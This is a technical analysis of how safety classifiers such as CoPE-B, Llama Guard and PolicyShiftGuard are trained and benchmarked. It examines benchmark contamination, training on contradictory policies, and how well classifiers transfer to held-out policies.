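| Subject area | Llama Guard 2 on a ban on discussing rival banks | Little beyond the format of the prompt |

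CoPE-B is listed under wording because the published claims of its developer, Zentropi, establish only that the test policies are worded differently from the training policies. Zentropi states that the test shares no content or policy text with the training data, and that it therefore measures how well the model generalises to new policy text. This rules out identical policies, but a training policy with one sentence reworded or one exception added would also count as new.

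The new policies may be close to the old ones. The training and test sets are splits of one internal dataset. The test covers seven subjects, and Zentropi separately publishes seven reference policies for the harm areas it trained the model on. As with the first CoPE model, a new policy will often fall between two levels of strictness that the model has already learned.

Zentropi could measure the distance by finding, for each test policy, the training policy that assigns the most similar labels to the test items. In symbols, the nearest disagreement rate of a test policy p is

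d_near(p) = min d(p, p′), taken over all training policies p′.

Suppose a test policy on hate speech protects people on the basis of religion and nationality, and the nearest training policy also protects people with disabilities. If 6 of 300 test posts insult people with disabilities and the two policies agree on the rest, the nearest disagreement rate is 2%. A model that recognised the resemblance and applied the training policy from memory would label 98% of the posts correctly. If the rate were 30%, it would label 70% correctly.

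The results by subject suggest that training on Zentropi's labelling habits didn't help CoPE-B everywhere. Its average F1 was 0.81, compared with 0.76 for the Gemma model it is based on. It scored 0.15 higher than that model on toxicity and 0.12 higher on violence, but 0.05 lower on drugs and 0.06 lower on sexual content. If the training had given it a large, general advantage, it should have scored higher on every subject. But the pattern could also arise if the test policies were closer to the training policies on some subjects than on others. Zentropi says it will publish a separate benchmark of how well models follow different policies on the same content, which should be more informative.

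### Where the common benchmarks have served as training data

Comparisons of safety classifiers often use the same five public datasets. Four of them have training splits, and developers have trained classifiers on all four. Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026) drew heavily on these splits to train GGuard, a classifier they built from Google's Gemma 3 12B and describe in *GuardEval*.

| Benchmark | Training split | Classifiers known to have used its training data |
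|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | No | None of those below |
| ToxicChat | Yes | GGuard |
| WildGuardMix | Yes | WildGuard, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, GGuard, some of Sreedhar and colleagues' models |
| Aegis 2.0 | Yes | NVIDIA's AegisGuard and Nemotron safety guards, GGuard, some of Sreedhar and colleagues' models |
| BeaverTails | Yes | BeaverDam, GGuard |

The list is incomplete, since many developers don't disclose their training data. Even when they do, datasets with different names can share a source. Llama Guard's developers took their prompts from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, and Ghosh and colleagues took some of the prompts for Aegis 2.0 from it too. Llama Guard may therefore have trained on prompts that are now in the Aegis 2.0 test split, even though it predates Aegis 2.0.

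Training on a benchmark's data doesn't guarantee a large lead. Oblakov and colleagues flagged NVIDIA's Nemotron safety guard because its training data partly derive from Aegis 2.0 and overlap with the test split. Its F1 of 0.87 on the Aegis 2.0 prompts was the highest of the 15 classifiers in their main comparison, but only 0.01 above several competitors. Either the overlap helped little or the competitors had similar advantages. Oblakov and colleagues searched only their own training data, so their audit can't show which explanation is correct.

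GuardEval combines 13 datasets, including the four with training splits, and is meant for both training and evaluation. It has 166,488 prompts and a test set of nearly 6,700 samples. On prompts, GGuard's F1 was 0.832, compared with 0.641 for OpenAI's moderation service, 0.614 for Llama Guard and 0.278 for WildGuard.

GGuard had an advantage that a classifier can't get from reading a policy. Machlovi and colleagues converted the original labels to "safe" or "unsafe" without relabelling the items, so the test follows the conventions of many annotation projects. For example, a user's question about being attracted to an aunt, taken from a dataset about social norms, is labelled unsafe. A classifier trained on that dataset can learn that the annotators treat immoral behaviour as unsafe, but one that follows an ordinary safety policy would let the question pass.

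GGuard kept part of its lead on five benchmarks from outside GuardEval, where its average F1 was 0.782, against 0.703 for OpenAI and 0.66 for Llama Guard. Its lead over OpenAI was 0.08, down from 0.19 on GuardEval, and its lead over Llama Guard was 0.12, down from 0.22. But three of the five sets concern hate speech or offensive language, and GuardEval includes MetaHate, which combines more than 60 datasets in that field. The outside sets need checking for overlap with MetaHate before anyone treats them as unseen.

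Unfamiliar data alone cannot explain WildGuard's score of 0.278. Machlovi and colleagues average the F1 of the safe and unsafe classes, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores a/(1 + a), where a is the share of items for which that answer is right. On a balanced test, that is 0.33. WildGuard scored between 0.69 and 0.89 on the four component datasets they report separately. Its low score on the combined test probably comes from the datasets on hate speech and social norms, which follow other definitions, or from a problem with the setup.

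### Should everyone use the same taxonomy?

Some overlap is deliberate. *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, Meta's model card for Llama Guard 3, says that models are hard to compare because each follows its own policy and is expected to do better on data labelled under a similar one. Meta wants the industry to adopt a common standard, and trained Llama Guard 3 on the 13 hazard categories of MLCommons, an industry consortium, plus one for the abuse of code interpreters.

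A shared taxonomy makes scores easier to compare. If two classifiers and a test set all use the same definition of hate speech, a difference in recall is more likely to reflect how well each classifier detects it. But a shared taxonomy also leaves few or no items that the training policy and target policy label differently, and those items are needed to tell whether either classifier follows the policy in its prompt.

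Meta's own results illustrate both effects. On its internal English test, which uses the MLCommons taxonomy, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.939, Llama Guard 2 had 0.877, and GPT-4 had 0.805 with the taxonomy in its prompt. These figures help an operator who wants to enforce the MLCommons categories. They don't show that Llama Guard 3 is better than GPT-4 at following a written taxonomy, because Llama Guard 3 had trained on this one and GPT-4 had not. On XSTest, a public benchmark, Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 had the same F1, although Llama Guard 3 raised fewer false alarms.

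Other developers have also moved towards common categories. Ghosh and colleagues built the core of their taxonomy from categories that overlap with those of OpenAI, Google's Perspective, Llama Guard and MLCommons, partly to simplify evaluation. Górski and colleagues adopted a competitor's five categories so that both systems would use the same definitions. These decisions are sensible, but they make it less likely that a benchmark from another organisation will test whether a classifier can follow rules that differ from those it was trained on.

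A tester can keep the shared taxonomy for comparing detection and derive new policies from it for testing transfer. The MLCommons category for specialised advice, as Llama Guard 3 uses it, covers medical, legal and financial advice. One new policy, for a law firm's chatbot, could permit legal advice and forbid medical advice, while another, for a clinic, does the reverse. A reply that explains how to contest a will is then allowed under the first policy and forbidden under the second, and a reply that recommends a dose of a drug gets the opposite labels, so each reply forms a flip pair. The new policies derive from the same taxonomy for every classifier, and memorising the original category does not help a classifier get both labels in a pair right.

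### How to look for overlap

The first step is to compare lists of sources, which doesn't require access to the texts. *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026), a study of compact text classifiers, grades test datasets by their overlap with the training data. A dataset is "unseen" only if the training data include nothing from the same dataset or corpus and fewer than 0.5% of the test items match a training text. It is "seen: split" if the training data include its source but the matches stay below 0.5%, and "seen: overlap" otherwise. By this standard, the WildGuardMix test split could never count as unseen for WildGuard, however thoroughly its developers removed duplicates.

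The second step is text matching. The tester converts the test and training texts to lower case, removes differences in spacing and looks for exact matches, then for long shared sequences of words. *Joint or Per-Option?* counts a match if at least 80% of a test item's eight-word sequences occur within one training text. A 20-word post has 13 such sequences. Changing the tenth word breaks eight of them and leaves 5/13, or 38%, so this rule can miss a copy with one changed word. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which covers text and images, searches for shared sequences of 13 tokens (words or parts of words) and for matching images.

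The search itself is worth testing. Oblakov and colleagues put benchmark items back into their training data and confirmed that the search found them, including copies with 20% of the text cut off. But it missed translations. For the same set of attack prompts, the search found at least 27.1% overlap in the Russian version and 0.07% in the English one.

Looser matching rules catch more copies but also flag texts that are not copies. Oblakov and colleagues' early rule, based on sequences of four characters, would have removed 92% to 96% of their candidate training texts. A later rule for near matches deleted too many of the harmless texts they had paired with harmful ones on the same subject.

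Embedding similarity can find paraphrases that text matching misses. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists, and the tester inspects the training texts closest to each test item. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) reports exact and semantic duplicates separately, which is good practice because they need different checks. A question about how a poison works and a request for help using it may have very similar embeddings but opposite labels, so people should read the closest matches before deleting them.

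Policies need a separate comparison because similar wording is a poor guide to whether two policies assign the same labels. Changing "forbidden" to "allowed" in one sentence may reverse hundreds of labels, and two policies with no sentence in common may agree on every item. After searching for copied policy text, the tester should therefore label a sample under each test policy and its closest training policies, as in the calculation for CoPE-B.

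### When the training data are secret

Most of these checks require the training data. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Meta trained the Llama Guard family on an unreleased internal dataset, and Google trained ShieldGemma on a closed one. Górski and colleagues could remove only the benchmark items that overlapped with their own classifier's training data. They ran Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard on the same cleaned benchmarks, which may still have contained items those models were trained on.

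Searching an open fine-tuning dataset can't fully rule out overlap, because the base model was already trained on a much larger collection of text. Oblakov and colleagues searched the data they used to fine-tune Qwen3-0.6B, but that search doesn't cover the model's pretraining data, which may well include benchmarks that have been public for years.

Outside researchers sometimes infer overlap from a drop in accuracy on new prompts. Young found that Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of newly written ones, and suggested that training on the public prompts might explain the gap. For Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, the gap was only 6.5 points. However, the two sets of prompts also differed in other ways. Of the 145 new prompts, 135 were harmful and many were designed to disguise the user's intent, while the public ones included hundreds of benign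 conversations. A classifier that rarely flags anything would do worse on the new prompts whether or not it had been trained on the public ones.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme drop for a detector called protectai-v2, from an F1 of 1.000 on a set that overlaps with public data to 0.000 on an unseen one, and attributes it to memorisation. An F1 of zero means the detector correctly flagged no harmful items. This could also happen if the detector looks for attempts to override a chatbot's instructions and the new set contains direct harmful requests. To separate memorisation from a change of task, the tester would need new items of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones, labelled under the same rules.

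Writing new policies is more reliable than trying to reconstruct a secret dataset. If the tester writes a policy after training ends, the policy's exact text can't have influenced the model. The policy may still resemble one in the training data, so it should include combinations of rules that developers are unlikely to have chosen.

The developers should also run the final test only once. Oblakov and colleagues used three development sets repeatedly to choose between versions of their classifier and reserved a fourth set until they had finished. On chatbot replies, the final model wrongly flagged 4.3% and 19.3% of the safe items in two of the development sets, but 56.3% in the reserved set. The reserved set had only 71 safe replies, all from role-play conversations, so its unusual content may explain much of the difference. Even so, testing on the development sets had not revealed the problem.

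A new test loses some of its value when the tester publishes it, because later models can train on it. Publishing a sample and keeping the rest private delays this, but outsiders can't check the private labels. The tester can instead publish everything after each round and write new policies for the next. The tester can reuse the old content if the new policies change enough of its labels.

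## Training on many policies and how far it transfers

A classifier trained under a single policy gains nothing by reading it. Developers can change this by showing the same content under policies that require different labels. One way to compare their methods is to calculate the highest accuracy a classifier could reach on the training data without reading the policy. The lower this ceiling is, the more the model gains from reading the policy. If an item appears under n policies and violates k of them, a classifier that always gives it the same label is right at most max(k, n − k)/n of the time. The ceiling for that item is 100% if all the policies agree about it and 50% if half of them prohibit it.

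### Dropping categories from Llama Guard's prompt

Inan and colleagues altered Llama Guard's training prompts in three ways. They removed random categories that the item didn't violate and kept the label. They removed every category that the item violated and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers between examples and adjusted the expected answers to match. The table applies these changes to the earlier question about burgling a neighbour's house.

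| Categories in the prompt | Correct output | Shortcut that fails |
|---|---|---|
| All six, with Criminal Planning as number 6 | unsafe, 6 | Calling everything safe |
| Three, with Criminal Planning as number 2 | unsafe, 2 | Always answering "6"; treating a short list as a sign of "safe" |
| The five others | safe | Labelling by a general sense of harm |

The second change makes the first necessary. If short lists appeared only with the label "safe", the model could predict the label from the number of categories and ignore their content.

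These changes still leave one shortcut, because each category keeps the same description throughout. A model can memorise what Criminal Planning covers, check whether that name is in the list and ignore the description. It would then handle a deleted category correctly, but would fail if an operator kept the category and rewrote its description to permit questions about burglary.

Some of the altered examples may reward this shortcut. If an example about buying an illegal gun loses the weapons category but keeps Criminal Planning, its new label is "safe", although Criminal Planning arguably still covers it.

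Inan and colleagues' tests of adaptability compare different prompts and further fine-tuning, so they don't isolate the effect of dropping categories. In the fine-tuning test, Llama Guard needed only 20% of ToxicChat's training data to perform about as well as its base model did with all of it. Training on one taxonomy therefore made it easier to learn another from labelled examples. This differs from the transfer needed when an operator only edits the prompt and provides no labelled examples.

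### Contradictory labels in CoPE

CoPE's training policies vary the definitions as well as the categories, so the model can't rely on memorising a definition. In this method, which Chakrabarti and colleagues call "Contradictory Example Training", the model trains on the same posts with different labels under different versions of each policy. If 10 of 25 versions permit a post, a classifier that ignores the policy can label it correctly under at most 15 of the 25, or 60%.

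They conclude that following the text is "the only viable path to accurate performance". That is too strong, because a classifier that ignores the policy can still reach 100% accuracy on posts that every version labels the same way. A classifier that only moves its cut-off according to how strict the policy sounds would also match many of the other labels, unless two versions each prohibit a post that the other allows.

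The best available comparison is with Google's ShieldGemma-9B, which, like CoPE-A, was built from Gemma 2. CoPE-A's F1 was 4 to 21 points higher on four of the developers' sets, but only 2 points higher on Ethos. A better base model can't explain these differences, but the two classifiers also learned from different content and labels, which could. Training a second CoPE model on the same posts with only one policy per subject would show how much the contradictory policies contribute.

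### A loss that compares two policies

PolicyShiftGuard is a pair of image classifiers, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, that the developers of PolicyShiftBench fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL. *PolicyShiftGuard* describes two stages of training. In the first, the models learned from 3,000 prompts, each with an image and seven policies. The developers shuffled the order and numbering of the policies for the same reason Llama Guard's developers shuffled categories.

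The second stage used 1,908 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same image, but one has a policy that forbids it and the other has one that permits it. A classifier that ignores the policy can score at most 50% on these pairs.

The developers also added a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

L_pair = max(0, m − [s(q⁺) − s(q⁻)])

Here q⁺ is the prompt with the forbidding policy, q⁻ is the prompt with the permitting policy, and s is the model's score for answering that the image is a violation. The margin m is how much higher the score should be for q⁺ than for q⁻. The scores in the table are invented, the margin is 1, and the model flags the image when its score is above 0.

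| Model's behaviour | s(q⁺) | s(q⁻) | Difference | L_pair | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the policy | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 of 2 |
| Reacts slightly to the policy | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 of 2 |
| Reacts strongly but flags both | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| Reacts strongly and labels both correctly | 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 0 | 2 of 2 |

A policy-blind model gives both prompts the same score, so its loss on every pair is m, however well it recognises harm. The third row shows why this term isn't enough by itself: it depends only on the difference between the scores, not on whether each score falls on the correct side of zero. The full loss therefore has three more terms:

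L = L_CE + λ_l L_label + λ_p L_pair + λ_w L_cat

L_CE trains the classifier to produce the exact answer, L_label trains it to separate the correct verdict from the wrong one on each prompt, and L_cat trains it to give the number of the violated category. The λ values are loss weights.

Even without L_pair, training on the paired prompts penalises a model that ignores the policy. Its lowest possible L_CE is ln 2, or about 0.69, per prompt, which it reaches by giving each answer a probability of 50%. The developers tested whether L_pair mattered by training without it. The 7B model's F1, averaged over the benchmark's two halves, was 59.2% without L_pair and 76.9% with it. For the 3B model, the figures were 56.1% and 66.7%.

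Without L_pair, both models did worse than after the first stage alone, when they averaged 72.9% and 65.8%. So more training on contradictory prompts alone did not improve the models. But the published error estimates come from evaluating the same trained model several times, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

The pair term can still reward the classifier for attending to how strict a policy sounds if the forbidding policy usually sounds stricter. Some of the policies written for the second stage prevent this. Under their published rules, a dating app forbids a nude painting that a museum permits, and the museum forbids a bikini photograph that the dating app permits. But the new policies on culture, privacy and text inside images are nested, meaning that for each topic one policy forbids everything the other does and more.

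### When a new policy is no longer foreign

Training on many policies makes a policy-reading test harder to design. Any rewritten boundary is unfamiliar to a classifier trained on one policy, but training on dozens may already have covered every rule in a new policy, so that only the combination of rules is new.

For example, PolicyShiftBench's Indian policy is held out of training, but each of its bans appears in the training policies. A first-stage policy for global advertising forbids beef, offensive gestures and breaches of cultural taboos, along with pork, alcohol and tattoos. A second-stage policy for a Mediterranean food site forbids only the gestures and the breaches of taboo.

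Other held-out policies are less like the training policies. An anti-spam policy for text inside images forbids web links, which every training policy on that subject allows. The bank's identity-check policy forbids everything it doesn't explicitly permit, which reverses the usual form. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the items that test these policies.

| Held-out policies | What is new | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | PolicyShiftGuard-7B | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
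|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three on culture and religion (255 items) | The combination of bans | 45.5 | 80.8 | 83.1 |
| Anti-spam policy (78 items) | A ban on web links | 65.4 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| Bank's identity check (150 items) | The form of the rule | 4.7 | 15.3 | 92.0 |

The base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, flagged very little on this half, so its accuracy was close to the share of items that each policy permits. After training, it nearly matched Gemini on new combinations of bans it had been trained on, but it was 15 points behind Gemini on the policy with a new ban and failed on the reversed rule.

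This pattern is suggestive at best, because there are only three groups of policies and each was tested on different images. One possible explanation is that PolicyShiftGuard may have learned to identify what an image shows and check whether it is on the list of forbidden things. A photograph of a meal shows nothing on such a list, so this method would pass it even under the bank's policy. The method does depend on the policy's text, and it would work for an operator whose policy is a list of bans.

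Unseen policy text alone is therefore not enough to test a classifier trained this way. The tester should report results separately for new combinations, new bans and new forms of rule, because success on new combinations doesn't imply success on the other two.

### Familiar and held-out policies compared

The next table compares results on the half of PolicyShiftBench that uses the first-stage training policies with results on the half that uses held-out ones. All figures are percentages. The last five models did not receive PolicyShiftGuard's training.

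| Model | F1, familiar | F1, held-out | Pair score, familiar | Pair score, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.8 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 70.4 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 85.6 | 47.8 | 79.0 | 50.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 67.0 | 74.2 | 45.4 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.5 | 27.0 | 25.7 | 11.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 61.7 | 37.1 | 32.1 | 22.6 |
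| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.0 | 12.1 | 9.5 | 0.0 |

Of the two PolicyShiftGuard models, the 3B model has the higher pair score on the training policies, but it scores 20 points lower than the 7B model on the held-out policies. Someone who tested only on the training policies would therefore have chosen the model that transfers less well.

The 7B model's F1 falls by 19.8 points, but its pair score falls by only 3.4. The bank's policy explains much of this difference. The model mislabels about 127 of that policy's 150 items, which is 42% of its errors on the held-out half, although the policy's items barely affect the pair score.

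Without the 150 items, the 7B model's accuracy is 79.5%, ahead of Gemini at 75.9% and GPT-5.4 at 72.0%. On all 1,000 items, Gemini leads the 7B model by 78.3% to 69.9%. The high pair score is good evidence that the model transfers to most of the held-out policies, but it barely reflects the model's worst failure.

The two halves also differ in difficulty. Nudity accounts for 386 of the 1,000 familiar items but only 66 of the held-out ones, while culture and religion together account for 92 familiar items and 255 held-out ones. Comparison with models trained on neither half can help separate this difference from the effect of training, but the result depends on which model is used. Gemini's pair score is 10.5 points higher on the held-out half, so relative to Gemini, the 7B model's drop of 3.4 points looks like a loss of about 14. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score is 9.5 points lower on the held-out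 half, so relative to that model, the 7B model's drop looks like a gain of about 6.

A better design would train two copies of the same model, one on each half's policies, and test both copies on both halves. Both copies would see the same test images and policies, so the difference in their performance on each half would show the advantage of having trained on that half's policies.

The two training stages allow a similar comparison within one model. After the first stage, the 7B model's pair score was 83.1% on familiar policies and 57.5% on held-out ones. The second stage lowered the familiar-policy score to 73.8% and raised the held-out score to 70.4%. The 3B model did not improve on held-out policies, where its score went from 52.2% to 50.5%.

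### Training under a single image policy

Piao and colleagues studied the opposite problem, image classifiers that learn only one policy. They argue that standard fine-tuning makes a model overfit to that policy and can damage its general ability to follow instructions. In an extreme example, the model they fine-tuned on SafeEditBench's loosest policy classified every image as safe.

SafeEditBench's five policies are designed to conflict with common sense as well as with one another. The second-loosest policy allows sexually suggestive images but forbids the desecration of national symbols. The second-strictest forbids images that make sadness or hopelessness look attractive. A classifier that relies on ordinary social norms should do best on the middle policies and worse on the looser and stricter ones.

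Piao and colleagues first trained their own classifier, SafeGuard-VL, to describe harmful images without judging them, using about 100,000 images. The base model's captions tended to leave out sexual or violent details, so a second model put them back. They wanted the classifier to learn what an image contains without also learning a fixed boundary between safe and unsafe.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model receives an image and a policy, writes an answer and earns a reward if its label is correct under that policy. Piao and colleagues also trained a version with this stage alone, on the same data as an earlier classifier, QwenGuard-7B. *PolicyShiftGuard* reports scores for both models on SafeEditBench and on UnsafeBench, which has one fixed policy.

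| Model | UnsafeBench, F1 (%) | SafeEditBench, average F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.7 | 48.7 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 43.6 | 32.8 |
| SafeGuard-VL, reinforcement learning only | 62.4 | 45.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 61.0 | 55.1 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 64.1 | 61.7 |

QwenGuard is slightly better than the general Qwen model at detecting harm under the fixed policy, but 16 points worse across the five conflicting ones. The reinforcement-learning version of SafeGuard-VL avoids most of this loss and detects harm much better. It is 3 points below the general model on SafeEditBench, though, so its training seems to have preserved the ability to adapt but not improved it.

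Both PolicyShiftGuard models beat the general model on SafeEditBench, the larger one by 13 points. This is useful evidence of transfer because another team wrote the policies and labelled the images. But it doesn't show that the PolicyShiftGuard models follow each rule closely. SafeEditBench's policies are ordered by strictness, so some of the gain could come from judging better how strict a policy sounds.

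### Policies in a different format

A classifier may learn to apply many policies to one kind of material and still fail on another kind. *UniGuard* compares results on DynaBench's chatbot conversations with results on PolicyGuardBench's records of AI agents. The table gives F1 in percent.

| Model | DynaBench | PolicyGuardBench |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-4B | 75.5 | 59.3 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 72.0 | 87.6 |
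| UniGuard-0.6B | 74.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.9 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 70.4 | 8.0 |

DynaGuard and PolicyGuard each score higher than the other on their own developers' benchmark. DynaGuard was trained on many different rules, but its score on agent records is below the 67% that a classifier would get on a balanced test by flagging everything. PolicyGuard seems to transfer better, scoring 72.0% on DynaBench, but that is only slightly more than the 70.4% for Qwen3Guard, which has a fixed taxonomy.

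The Qwen3Guard result is puzzling because Feng and colleagues found that a larger version caught only 2% of DynaBench's violations. The two teams must have presented the task differently or converted the model's answers into labels differently, so small differences between models on this benchmark deserve little weight.

UniGuard varied the format of the content, rewriting 1,000 cases from public safety datasets as single prompts, replies, longer conversations and records of one or several agents. During training, one term in the loss pulled together the model's internal representations of different versions of the same case. This training raised the F1 of its 0.6-billion-parameter base model from 4.3% to 64.8% on PolicyGuardBench and from 56.7% to 74.9% on DynaBench.

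Most of that improvement probably came from learning to handle agent records and long conversations, since the main training set was built around formats rather than conflicting policies. In a separate experiment, the developers added PolicyGuardBench's training policies. F1 on that benchmark rose from 64.78% to 70.26%, but scores on DynaBench and on ATBench, a test of agent safety, barely changed. The added training therefore helped only with similar policies and did not improve policy-following in general.

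### Training with written reasoning

Writing out its reasoning might help a classifier transfer to new policies, because it has to relate the content to the rules before it answers. Sreedhar and colleagues' results on CoSApien's unusual policies give some support for this for text.

*PolicyShiftGuard* reports the opposite result for images. It compares models after the first stage, all trained on the same 3,000 examples, with or without a short explanation before each label. All figures are percentages.

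| Model and training | F1, familiar | Pair score, familiar | F1, held-out | Pair score, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, labels only | 85.2 | 76.2 | 46.4 | 52.2 |
| 3B, with reasoning | 73.5 | 51.0 | 49.5 | 41.9 |
| 7B, labels only | 87.8 | 83.1 | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| 7B, with reasoning | 78.2 | 60.3 | 49.7 | 41.4 |

Reasoning lowered the pair score by 10 to 25 points in every comparison. It improved only the 3B model's F1 on held-out policies, by 3 points.

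The gap grew after the second stage. In that stage, the models with reasoning used reinforcement learning while the others used the pair loss, so the difference could come from either the reasoning or the training method.

The training data may explain why the two studies disagree. Sreedhar and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary safety data, where a general sense of harm is usually enough to predict the label. Reasoning about the rules in writing may have helped the model keep using them. PolicyShiftGuard's training prompts already required the model to use the policy, so reasoning could add less.

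The quality of the explanations may matter too. A model wrote PolicyShiftGuard's three-sentence explanations after receiving the correct answer, the relevant rule and a list of facts about the image. The classifier has to find those facts on its own, and a mistake in the first sentence of its explanation can cause errors in the rest. Since the studies also used different kinds of content, neither shows that reasoning helps or harms transfer in general. A more direct test would be to train on CoPE's contradictory text examples with and without explanations and compare the pair scores.

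### CoPE-B's average results

Zentropi reports that CoPE-B, its newer classifier, has an average F1 of 0.81 across seven subjects, compared with 0.78 for GPT-5.4 and 0.52 for Llama Guard 4. The company calculated these scores using its own policies and labels.

CoPE-B's lead over GPT-5.4 depends heavily on toxicity, where it was 0.22 ahead. If the average weights all seven subjects equally, toxicity contributes 0.22/7, or about 0.03, which is the entire lead. The two models are about equal on the other six subjects together. Toxicity labels are also the hardest to interpret.

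Matching GPT-5.4 on those six subjects is still a good result for a model that uses 3.8 billion parameters at a time, and it could save an operator a great deal of computing. But the averages don't show whether CoPE-B changes its label when the policy changes, which is the purpose of contradictory training. Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no benchmark or well-defined measure of this ability existed. PolicyShiftBench has since provided one for images, but CoPE-B accepts only text. Zentropi has promised a benchmark but had not released it when it last updated CoPE-B's model card in May 2026.
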